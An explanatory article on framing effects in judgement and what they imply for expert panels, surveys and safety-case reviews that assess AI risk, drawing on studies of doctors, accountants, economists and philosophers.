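# How framing affects expert panels that assess AI risk

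## What is a framing effect, and what do panels on AI risk judge?

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently. Framing effects matter for AI risk because governments, companies and researchers ask expert panels to judge how dangerous advanced AI is. Most of the events these panels assess have never happened, so nobody can check whether the wording led a panel to a wrong answer.

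In the standard demonstration of a framing effect, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between programs A and B. A second group, of 155, read the same story and chose between programs C and D.

| Program | Wording, slightly shortened | Share choosing it |
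|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 78% |

The two versions describe the same outcomes. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so A is the same program as C. B and D both give a one-in-three chance that everyone lives and a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. The gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the sure program. A person could sensibly prefer either. But the share preferring the sure program fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost, and Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

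Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost adds less to how good or bad the outcome feels. When the options are described as lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600 (v(200) > ⅓v(600), where v is felt value), so people choose the sure program. When the options are described as deaths, the reference point is no deaths, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600 (v(−400) < ⅔v(−600)), so people choose the gamble. It is disputed whether this shift is always a mistake, because a speaker's choice of words can itself convey information.

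### Equivalence and emphasis

A frame is a way of describing a question or case that emphasizes some features over others. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist Druckman (2001) found that scholars used the word in conflicting ways, and he sorted their experiments into two types.

In equivalence framing, the two descriptions are logically or numerically the same, as in the disease problem. Besides contrasts between good and bad news, Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, includes changes of scale, such as giving the same rate per 100 people or per 10,000. In an AI example, reviewers might read either that a filter stops 99% of requests for help with a weapon, or that it lets one in a hundred through.

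In emphasis framing, descriptions of the same thing stress different true considerations. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or public safety. A description of an AI coding agent could likewise lead with the hours it works unsupervised or with the second system that logs everything it does. Whichever comes first gains salience, meaning it draws more attention, whether or not it is more relevant.

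Equivalence framing allows a cleaner experiment than emphasis framing. A careful reader can work out one version from the other, so new facts cannot explain a changed verdict. The same is true of emphasis framing only if both versions contain all the facts and differ only in which ones they make prominent. If one group of reviewers is never told about the logging, the groups have different evidence and their verdicts may reasonably differ.

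Some pairs of wordings are borderline cases of equivalence framing. In the mid-1970s, about 22% of Americans would "forbid" a speech by a Communist, while 44 to 48% would "not allow" it. Druckman accepts such pairs as equivalence framing only where the wordings mean the same thing. In AI surveys, the response format, or the form in which a person has to give the answer, is also a borderline case. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half their respondents to estimate the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 or 50 years. They asked the other half to estimate the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. In principle, both formats should produce the same probability curve, but the two groups' curves differed considerably.

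### Effects that resemble framing

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to avoid it when they asked 272 AI experts to imagine a world that makes "pragmatic" efforts to reduce AI risk. They could have quantified the effort, for instance as a percentage of GDP, but they worried that experts would anchor on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They kept the description short instead, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. A single question can also combine an anchor with a change of frame. For example, a form that requests odds of "1 in X" and prints sample odds beside the box changes the response format and introduces possible anchors.

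Order effects come from what a person read or answered just before. Druckman describes an American survey in which 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters into the country. When the identically worded question followed one about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, 73% would. He suggests treating the two questions as a unit, in which case order works much like emphasis, because the earlier question brings fairness to mind.

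Grace and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Before asking respondents when machines could take over all occupations, they asked when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They asked a similar question about all "tasks" without these preliminary questions. Respondents gave much later dates for all occupations than for all tasks, and it is unclear how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the preliminary questions.

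People also contradict themselves for no traceable reason. In the same survey, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell with time, as if AI were less likely to reach a milestone within twenty years than within ten. Haste or misreading seems the most likely cause. Such errors tend to go in different directions, so they mostly cancel out in a large group's average, whereas a frame shifts the group's answers in one direction.

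A panel's estimate may also depend on who sits on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median probability of 40 to 60% that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The organisers had adapted the question from Grace and colleagues' survey, where the median among AI researchers was 5%. Several things differed between the two surveys, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, AI had advanced for more than two years in between, and the organisers had added a remark containing the word "unimpeded" and replaced the free numerical answer with bands.

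### Four kinds of panel

Large surveys reach the most people and require the least work from each. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to more than 18,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Each answered alone and saw only a random part of the questionnaire. Most answers were a year, a probability or a rating. Researchers in this field have long worried about low response rates. Before Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* came out, he and Müller sent a questionnaire to the hundred most cited AI researchers. In the covering letter, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered.

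Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate. The best-known one on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. Participants also had an incentive to argue persuasively with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* directly scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

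This isn't possible for questions about extinction by 2100, so participants also predicted each other's forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), in the hope that doing this well would require some understanding of the other side's position. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it doesn't protect against framing, because a wording that shifts everyone's forecasts in the same direction may not make their predictions of each other less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* draws on a newer project related to the tournament, a monthly panel of experts and superforecasters.

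A Delphi study collects judgements in repeated anonymous rounds, and panellists see a summary of the others' answers before they revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds they saw the reasons others had given and histograms of the ratings.

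The scale itself is a frame. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to such definitions could move individual risks above or below the 10% threshold they use for comparison. The panel also gave lower estimates for the world with pragmatic mitigations than for business as usual, but this is not a framing effect because the two scenarios involve different facts.

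The smallest panels consist of a few people reviewing a document. Often it is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The case states a safety objective. In the paper's example, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million per year. The case then gives the arguments that the system meets the objective, the evidence for them, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, so they look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true.

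A risk case argues the opposite of a safety case, that the danger is unacceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that outside experts write one about the same system and that regulators weigh it beside the developer's safety case, which would put the system "on trial". The term also covers arguments about advanced AI in general, which surveys sometimes ask respondents to judge. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will carry out a request to the letter, even where the result is not what people wanted, and asked researchers whether the argument points at an important problem. A general case is harder to refute with a test result than a case about one system, so the way its author presents it probably has more influence on how people judge it.

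### How a split-sample test works

Researchers measure a framing effect by splitting a panel in half at random, giving each half a different frame, and comparing the answers. Suppose panellist i would answer Yᵢ(A) to wording A and Yᵢ(B) to wording B. The framing effect on that person is Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B). Nobody can observe this difference directly, because answering one wording can influence a person's answer to the other. But random assignment ensures that the two halves differ only by chance before they see the question, so the average answer to A minus the average answer to B estimates the average effect across the panel.

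How large a gap chance could produce depends on the size of the groups. With groups the size of those in the disease problem, the standard error of the gap (roughly, the amount by which chance typically moves it) is about 5 percentage points, and the actual gap was 50. If a review team of ten were divided into two groups of five, each given one framing of the same problem, the standard error would be about 27 points, and even a gap of 50 could be due to chance. Surveys can easily run this kind of test, but a single team reviewing a safety case cannot.

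Showing both versions to the same person instead tests whether that person notices that the answers should agree. Tversky and Kahneman had 150 people make two choices about money, one between gains and one between losses, and 73% picked the same pair of options. They showed another 86 people the combined outcomes of each pair, which made it clear that a different pair left them $10 better off whatever happened, and all 86 chose it.

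The two halves' answers must also be in the same unit before they can be compared. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), some AI researchers gave a percentage for a fixed date and others gave a year for a fixed probability. Grace and colleagues handled this problem by collecting three pairs of years and probabilities from each person and fitting a curve through them, which gave the year of a 50% chance in either format. Some tests detect no framing effect. When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias in AI models to their definition of AI safety research, the priority that respondents gave to such research hardly changed (a standardised difference of 0.03, well within chance), and they pooled the two groups.

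A panel that sees only version A provides no information about Yᵢ(B), so its answers are as consistent with no framing effect as with a very large one. Adding panellists would give a more precise estimate of the answer to version A but leave the effect unknown. Agreement among panellists does not rule out a framing effect either, because the same description could have swayed them all. Saeri and colleagues, for example, define consensus on who is vulnerable or responsible as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% on it, and a panel could meet that standard because of the shared description. Panellists cannot work out the effect by introspection, because people are normally unaware of the alternative frames and of how those frames would change their preferences, as Tversky and Kahneman observe.

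A clear difference between the halves does not show which frame gives the better answer. Grace and colleagues did not know whether asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two formats equal weight.

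## Is it always a mistake to answer differently when the wording changes?

Most decision researchers would say that it is, because they hold that a rational judge gives the same answer to any two descriptions that state the same facts. They call this principle invariance. Researchers can use it to detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a panellist puts a risk at 5% under one wording and at 20% under an equivalent one, at least one figure must be wrong.

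McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that this reasoning depends on two hidden assumptions, both of which they think often fail. The first is that the choice of wording gives the judge no relevant information beyond its literal content. The second is that the judge's values are precise enough to rank any two options.

### What a choice of words gives away

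An 85% survival rate is logically equivalent to a 15% mortality rate. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to the two descriptions is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. When a listener can infer something relevant, the wording "leaks" information.

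Speakers choose their words in predictable ways. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reporting a research team's record to a manager were more likely to give the number of successes, rather than failures, if the team was strong than if it was weak. A manager who hears only about the failures therefore has some evidence that the team is poor. In an earlier study, people playing research supervisors had allocated more money to a team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with the same record described as 20 failures. That seems less foolish given that the wording can be evidence of a team's quality.

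This doesn't show that such inferences cause framing effects. People might notice the hint but still respond only to how pleasant or unpleasant the words sound. To find out, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, separated the inference from the wording. They divided 414 students into groups with different tasks.

Leong and colleagues asked students to rate a high-school basketball player's value to a team on a scale from 0 to 10. Students who read that he "made 40%" of his shots rated him 4.93 on average, and those who read that he "missed 60%" rated him 3.42, which is an ordinary framing effect. Other students read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" thought that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" thought 49%. The researchers then gave each of these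 estimates to a new student as background. All the new students read that the player "made 40% of his shots and missed 60%", so the wording no longer differed. They still rated him 5.50 if their estimate came from a student who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from one who had read "missed".

So the inference can produce a gap even when the player is described the same way, but it's less clear whether it produces the whole gap. The standardised effect was 0.40 with inference alone and 0.81 with the original wordings. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a separate effect of the wording. People may also give more weight to a written estimate than to a half-conscious guess.

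In a second experiment, with 364 people recruited online, Leong and colleagues tested whether the effect is smaller for people who know more about basketball. Someone who already knows what a typical player achieves doesn't need to guess it from the wording. The predicted gap between "made" and "missed" was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong in a basketball quiz, and 0.56 for people who got them all right. Their quiz scores made no difference to a framing effect about a medical treatment.

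If listeners draw information from a speaker's choice of wording, they should also consider who the speaker is. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competitors, but only occasionally when the speaker had less freedom to choose the wording. The leakage account doesn't easily explain the second result, because wording the speaker didn't choose gives listeners no hint, and they should learn to ignore it.

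Leakage can make it reasonable for an AI risk panel to respond to framing, but the panel may still reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer's safety case states that a filter "stops 99%" of dangerous requests. A reviewer may infer that 99% is good by industry standards. But the developer may have chosen the phrase because it sounds good, in which case the inference is sensible but wrong. In a split-sample test, reviewers can't learn anything about the filter from the choice of wording, because each reviewer is assigned a version at random. The organisers can remove much of the problem by stating how other filters perform.

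Leakage doesn't obviously explain the disease problem, because each version describes both programs in the same terms. For leakage to explain it, talking about lives saved would have to imply that the speaker recommends the sure program over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it does.

### Does "200 will be saved" mean at least 200?

The psychologist David Mandel points out in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015) that, in this problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open. A reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If so, the two wordings describe different sure programs, one that saves 200 people or more and one that saves 200 or fewer. A person can then prefer the sure program in one version and the gamble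 in the other without being inconsistent.

Mandel asked people how they read the number in a similar problem. 64% chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most", and he found the framing effect only among the "at least" readers. When he spelled out both outcomes ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share of "at least" readers fell to 24% and the wording no longer affected choices.

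In another of Mandel's experiments, 58% of people chose the sure program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. When he put "exactly" before the numbers, the shares were 59% and 43%. Other researchers have had trouble eliminating the effect this way. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group, compared with about 38 in Mandel's experiment, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". A colleague of theirs who always uses the word in a classroom version reported that, among 250 students, 63% chose the sure program with lives saved and 25% with deaths. Mandel published a reply defending his position.

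The most recent test, DeKay's (2026) *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, is larger. It gave 1,697 American adults choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and varied which parts of each outcome the descriptions mentioned. The framing effect persisted even with full descriptions. Most earlier studies had found that full descriptions eliminate it, so the question isn't settled. But DeKay seems right that ambiguity about the numbers may be enough to cause a framing effect but doesn't appear to be necessary. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar effects occur with gambles for fixed sums of money, where it is implausible to read a number as "at least" that number.

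The explanation is therefore partial, and it applies only where a description gives a number for part of an outcome and leaves the rest unstated. A forecast that safeguards "will prevent 40 of 60 attacks" does this. Adding "and fail to prevent the other 20" takes only a few words, so a panel has little reason to leave it out, whoever is right about the disease problem.

### Holding two frames at once

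In *Rational framing effects*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) is interested in people who know that two descriptions fit the same act and still value it differently under each. He doesn't defend the standard laboratory effects. In those experiments, he writes, people typically fail to notice that the descriptions match, and they back-pedal when someone points it out.

Bermúdez's example is Agamemnon, the king in Aeschylus's play who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter, even though following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. His preferences can be written F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o), where o is the sacrifice, F₁(o) is the sacrifice described as following the goddess's will, F₂(o) is the sacrifice described as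 murder, A is failing his ships and people, and ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He argues that they can be rational when a situation is too complex to judge on a single scale, because each frame brings out real reasons and a careful person has to take all of them seriously.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon has to choose between sailing and staying on either account, but if they are right, he welcomes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, which is a painful trade-off that doesn't violate invariance.

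A more modest defence requires only that values be imprecise, not that preferences run in a near-circle. The assumption that values are precise is the second one McKenzie and colleagues attack. Adapted to AI, their example has a reviewer who scores systems on safety and usefulness. She thinks a point of safety is worth between two and three points of usefulness, and she has no more exact view. System X scores 5 on both. System Y scores 4 on safety and 7.5 on usefulness. If w is the weight on safety, X beats Y by (5w + 5) − (4w + 7.5) = w − 2.5. This is negative when w is 2 and positive when w is 3, so her values don't determine which system is better. If she picks X under one description and Y under another, neither choice is an error. But if Y scored only 6 on usefulness, X would win by w − 1, which is positive over the whole range, and choosing Y would be a mistake under any wording.

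Both defences concern what people value, so they may justify different answers about whether a system is acceptable or which risk deserves priority. They don't justify different estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, because describing an event differently doesn't change how likely it is. A panellist whose belief is vague might find anything between 5% and 20% reasonable, and could defend either number, though she would do better to report the range. But vagueness alone doesn't explain why a panel would drift toward 20% under one wording and 5% under another.

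### Shifts that come from the response format

Under a parallel principle, procedure invariance, different ways of eliciting a preference should produce the same ranking. McKenzie and colleagues think it fails for the same reasons. The method of asking can also leak information. For instance, people often take a preselected option as a recommendation.

This helps less with the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats in Grace and colleagues' survey. Neither format describes AI more favourably, appeals to a different value, or gives only part of an outcome, which a reader might complete with "at least". The fixed years might hint at when the organisers expected the milestone, but that would be a poor reason for a specialist to change a forecast. Most likely, many respondents had no definite probability curve in mind and built one from whatever they were asked first. That is understandable,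 but it means their forecasts depend partly on the question format.

### Showing the panellist both versions

Kahneman proposed a way to avoid arguing about which descriptions are "really" equivalent. In a passage that McKenzie and colleagues quote, he lets the decision maker judge, "after due consideration of both problems", whether the differences between them justify different choices. He and Tversky expected people to want consistent answers, but they reported no figures.

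The available figures are mixed. In two experiments by the psychologist Deborah Frisch, 69% and 47% of the people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently said the versions should be treated the same. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When participants saw the descriptions together and could revise their ratings, only 15% of all participants changed anything. Arguments for and against invariance then led another 2% to make changes. These results count against Bermúdez's remark that people typically back-pedal.

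In both the beef experiment and a version of the disease problem, people who had shown a framing effect found it more reasonable than the others did. They may have understood something the others missed, or they may have been defending answers they had already given. A cautious panel organiser would therefore show each panellist both versions side by side and ask whether she accepts the difference between her answers or wants to remove it, and why.

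The equivalence pair from earlier described the same filter as stopping 99% of requests for help with a weapon or as letting one in a hundred through. A reviewer might rate the filter 8 out of 10 on the first wording and 5 on the second. She might explain that "lets through" sounded like a complaint, so she assumed that other filters do better. The organisers can find out how other filters do and tell everyone. Or she might say that "one in a hundred" made her think about volume, since 50,000 such requests a year would mean 500 successes. She could have worked that out from the 99% as well, so she will presumably want to drop the 8. She has no reason in either case to keep two ratings for one filter.

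In the emphasis pair, both descriptions of the coding agent contain the same facts, but one opens with its unsupervised hours and the other with the logging. The reviewer again has no reason to give two answers when asked how likely the agent is to destroy a customer's data within a year. But when asked whether the company should deploy it, she may stand by both reactions. The unsupervised hours trouble her because nobody could step in, and the log reassures her because somebody could trace the damage afterwards. She can keep both reasons, as Bermúdez recommends, but she has to say which weighs more because the company needs one answer.

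Comparing answers to differently worded questions sometimes exposes a conflict without helping to resolve it. For example, a researcher might give a 50% chance of some milestone by 2050, then name 2070 as the year when the chance first reaches 50%. She can see that she has to give up one of these answers, but the comparison doesn't show her which one.

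## Are experts less affected by framing than other people?

Experts are usually not much less affected by framing than other people. In most studies that gave both groups the same problems, their answers shifted by similar amounts when the wording changed. In one exception, senior economists showed no detectable response to a wording that seemed to affect their junior colleagues. In another, intelligence agents responded to framing more strongly than students did.

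### The expertise defence

Philosophers have developed the most detailed argument for trusting experts, because they use judgements about imagined cases as evidence. If a moral theory implies that a doctor may kill one patient to save five, most philosophers count that against the theory. In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began to find that these judgements vary with things that should make no difference, such as the order in which people read the cases. But until the early 2010s they had tested almost only laypeople, as Horvath and Wiegmann point out in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

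That gap allowed a reply known as the expertise defence. As Rini describes it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, the reply compares philosophers to mathematicians and physicists. Untrained people's mistakes about mathematics or physics are no reason to distrust the experts in those fields, so their unstable moral judgements are no reason to distrust philosophers. Someone could defend a panel on AI risk in the same way, by arguing that students may reverse their choices in the disease problem, but AI researchers have spent years thinking about AI.

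The comparison works only if training corrects the relevant kind of mistake. A mathematician with a wrong hunch will eventually find a counterexample. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubted that philosophers' intuitions are corrected in a similar way, but Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, replies that philosophers do get enough feedback. Much of that feedback presumably comes from other philosophers, though, and colleagues who have read the same description of a case may share the same error. Giving experts two wordings of the same case and comparing their answers is more informative.

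### Doctors and forensic clinicians

In the best-known experiment of this kind, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but more people died early on. In the mortality version, out of 100 people having surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. The survival version gives the same results as 90 people living through treatment, 68 alive after one year and 34 after five.

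All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive in the survival version. *Puzzle*, a short teaching piece on the experiment, reports that 84% of doctors chose surgery when given survival figures and 50% when given mortality figures. It calls the doctors surgeons, but McNeil and colleagues say only "physicians". The word "die" probably draws attention to the ten early deaths, which are the main argument against operating.

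These physicians were choosing as imaginary patients, so they may have set their professional habits aside. A later survey in Geneva was closer to doctors' everyday work. Researchers sent questionnaires to all 1,431 doctors in the city and to 1,121 recent hospital patients, and about 800 doctors and 730 patients replied. Both groups interpreted the results of a made-up trial comparing a new drug with an old one. Some respondents read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, others that 4% and 6% died. A third format gave only the relative reduction in deaths, which is one third for these figures.

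I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that the bias was similar in doctors and patients, and that people judged the drug most accurately when they saw all the formats together. The relative format isn't equivalent to the other two because it omits the baseline. A drop from 6 deaths in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 is also a fall of a third. Doctors should know to ask for the baseline, so the fact that they did no better than their patients is a stronger point against the expertise defence than the lung cancer result.

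Judging whether a patient will be violent is even closer to the work of a risk panel. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave clinicians an assessment of a psychiatric patient. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and others that 20 out of 100 such patients would commit one. *Communicating Violence Risk*, which describes a follow-up study, reports that clinicians in the original study were more likely to keep the patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100". About twice as many refused to discharge him, according to a summary by the software company Turtl.

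Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies call up more frightening images. A reader of "20 out of 100" may picture twenty people attacking someone, whereas "20%" suggests one patient who will probably do nothing. Leakage could also contribute, since "20 out of 100" sounds as if somebody had counted, and a clinician may reasonably trust a count more than a guess. Either way, the framing changed a kind of decision that these clinicians make professionally. We can't tell from this result whether they are more or less susceptible than other people.

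Studies of real treatment decisions are rarer. Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on additional therapy for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when the physician described outcomes negatively, but found no significant link between the description and the choice. Framing might matter less when a life is really at stake, but the study could also have missed an effect. It did not randomize the descriptions, and the physicians followed routines and tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, so framing varied little.

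### Accountants, managers and intelligence agents

If poor arithmetic caused framing effects, accountants should be nearly immune to them. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) tested 259 certified public accountants, who had practised for an average of eleven years, and 648 students. Each person answered one problem framed as gains and one framed as losses. The problems had the same structure, but one was the disease problem and the other was about business, so few people were likely to notice the connection.

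Among the accountants, 42% chose the gamble when the problem was about gains and 78% when it was about losses. Among the students, the figures were 30% and 65%. The accountants were more willing to gamble under both wordings, but the wording moved both groups by about 35 points. Both groups showed a slightly smaller effect on the business problem than on the disease problem, and the difference was about the same for each, so the accountants had no relative advantage on the business problem.

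The instructions also told everyone that the numbers were exact, so "$10 for sure" could not mean $9 or $11. Mandel's explanation, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", should therefore explain little of the effect here. Random error would have pushed people both ways equally, but 113 accountants chose the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, while only 20 did the opposite. Reyna and colleagues note that the effect was about as large as in a meta-analysis of earlier studies of ordinary samples.

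*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports much smaller effects in Norway, where Mayiwar adapted the disease problem to participants' own work. Financial advisers considered pension investments and managers considered layoffs, and both rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

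| Group | People | Average rating, gains | Average rating, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | 271 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Leaders in a municipality | 237 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Leaders at a hospital | 239 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

These gaps are between 0.15 and 0.18 standard deviations, while the accountants' gap, converted in the same way, is roughly 0.8. Differences in study design could explain this more simply than the idea that people resist framing in their own field. Mayiwar showed each person both versions of the same problem, one after the other, so anyone who noticed the match could keep their two answers consistent, which the accountants could not do. The effect was statistically significant in every group, although a Bayesian analysis slightly favored no effect among the advisers and the municipal leaders.

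In one study, experts were more affected by framing than other people. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave US intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 risky choices, worded as gains and as losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults fell in between.

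This finding needs some caution. *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reports a sample of 36 agents, 63 students and 54 other adults, and about six of the agents did administrative work. The problems were about saving lives from threats such as disease, which an agent may never have had to assess. The accountant study is far larger and found no difference in susceptibility between the groups, so experts seem more likely to be about as susceptible as other people than generally more susceptible. The accountants were slightly surer of their choices than the students, which agrees with the agent study's finding on confidence.

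### Economists and philosophers

The best evidence that experience reduces framing effects comes from *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (2007), an experiment whose participants didn't know they were taking part. Before a 2006 conference in Nottingham, the organisers emailed everyone who had submitted a paper, most of them experimental economists. Gächter, Orzen and colleagues varied one sentence of the email, so that half the recipients read about a discount for registering early and half about a penalty for registering late. The difference in price was $50 for everyone.

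Among the 45 junior participants, who were PhD students, 67% registered early after reading about a discount and 93% after reading about a penalty. Among the 75 senior participants, the figures were 88% and 81%. The framing seems to have affected the juniors but had no detectable effect on the seniors.

The numbers are small. The percentages correspond to six of 18 juniors registering late in the discount group and two of 27 in the penalty group. If two or three students had paid their fees a week earlier, the result would not have been statistically significant. The senior sample is too small to exclude an effect of up to about ten points in the usual direction. Seniority also came with other differences. A professor may have a travel budget and an assistant, while a student may have to wait for a department to approve the money. This could explain why more students registered late overall,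 but not why the wording would affect them.

The expertise defence was devised for moral philosophers, but earlier work by Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found them as prone to order effects as other people. Horvath and Wiegmann extended the test to five effects in a preregistered online experiment. They gave philosophers and laypeople five moral scenarios and randomly assigned each person to wordings expected to raise or lower agreement with a proposed action.

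In one scenario, a shark is heading for five swimmers. A man called Carl could divert it with loud noises, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five swimmers being saved in one wording and the fisherman being killed in the other. The other scenarios included a moral version of the disease problem, one based on mental accounting (treating equal sums or costs differently depending on how one groups them), and one with a decoy, an extra option that nobody should want but that makes another look better. A final scenario tested whether people judge their own acts differently from other people's.

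Across all five scenarios combined, the wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the biggest effect, and the only one among philosophers that was significant by the stricter of two standards. The choice between "saved" and "killed" in the shark case also affected laypeople, but it had no significant effect on philosophers.

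The shark case may be weaker evidence of a real advantage for philosophers than Horvath and Wiegmann take it to be. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even if the true effects are similar, and with five scenarios, some such differences are likely to arise by chance. Wiegmann later accepted that one might be sceptical about this result, while the philosophers' result on the disease problem would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

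A reader of their work also objected that saying the noises will result in the fisherman being killed might suggest that Carl wants him dead, in which case the two wordings wouldn't describe the same act. Horvath replied that nothing in the story supports this reading, so laypeople who adopt it have misunderstood the case and the philosophers have at least read it better. Careful reading is useful on a safety panel too. But the philosophers were still affected by framing in the disease problem, and nobody could have predicted which of the five effects they would resist without testing them.

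### Why expertise protects some judgements and not others

The psychologist Valerie Reyna, who led the studies of agents and accountants, explains both results with fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people store both the exact details of a description and its gist, or bottom-line meaning, and prefer to decide by the gist when they can.

In the disease problem, both programs save the same number of people on average, but one looks better when the options are reduced to their simplest gist. When the options are described as lives saved, the choice is between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, so the sure program looks better. When they are described as deaths, the choice is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. An accountant can calculate the averages correctly and still choose this way, because the averages are equal.

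Reyna's group has tested this by deleting the words "2/3 chance that nobody will be saved" from the gamble. These words add nothing to the average number of people saved, because two-thirds of zero is zero, so under Tversky and Kahneman's explanation removing them should make no difference. But they make the gist of the gamble worse than that of the sure program, and when researchers remove them, people often become indifferent between the options. It is less clear how far the theory explains differences between experts and novices. When researchers changed the problems to test the theory, students looked as biased as the agents, which supports the idea that agents rely more on gist. But accountants, who also have years of professional experience, showed no larger a framing effect than the students.

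In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (2018), Reyna argues that relying on gist is often a mark of good judgement. A doctor who sees at once that a patient is in danger does not need to multiply probabilities. On this view, an expert can do most of the job better than a novice and still be swayed just as easily by wording.

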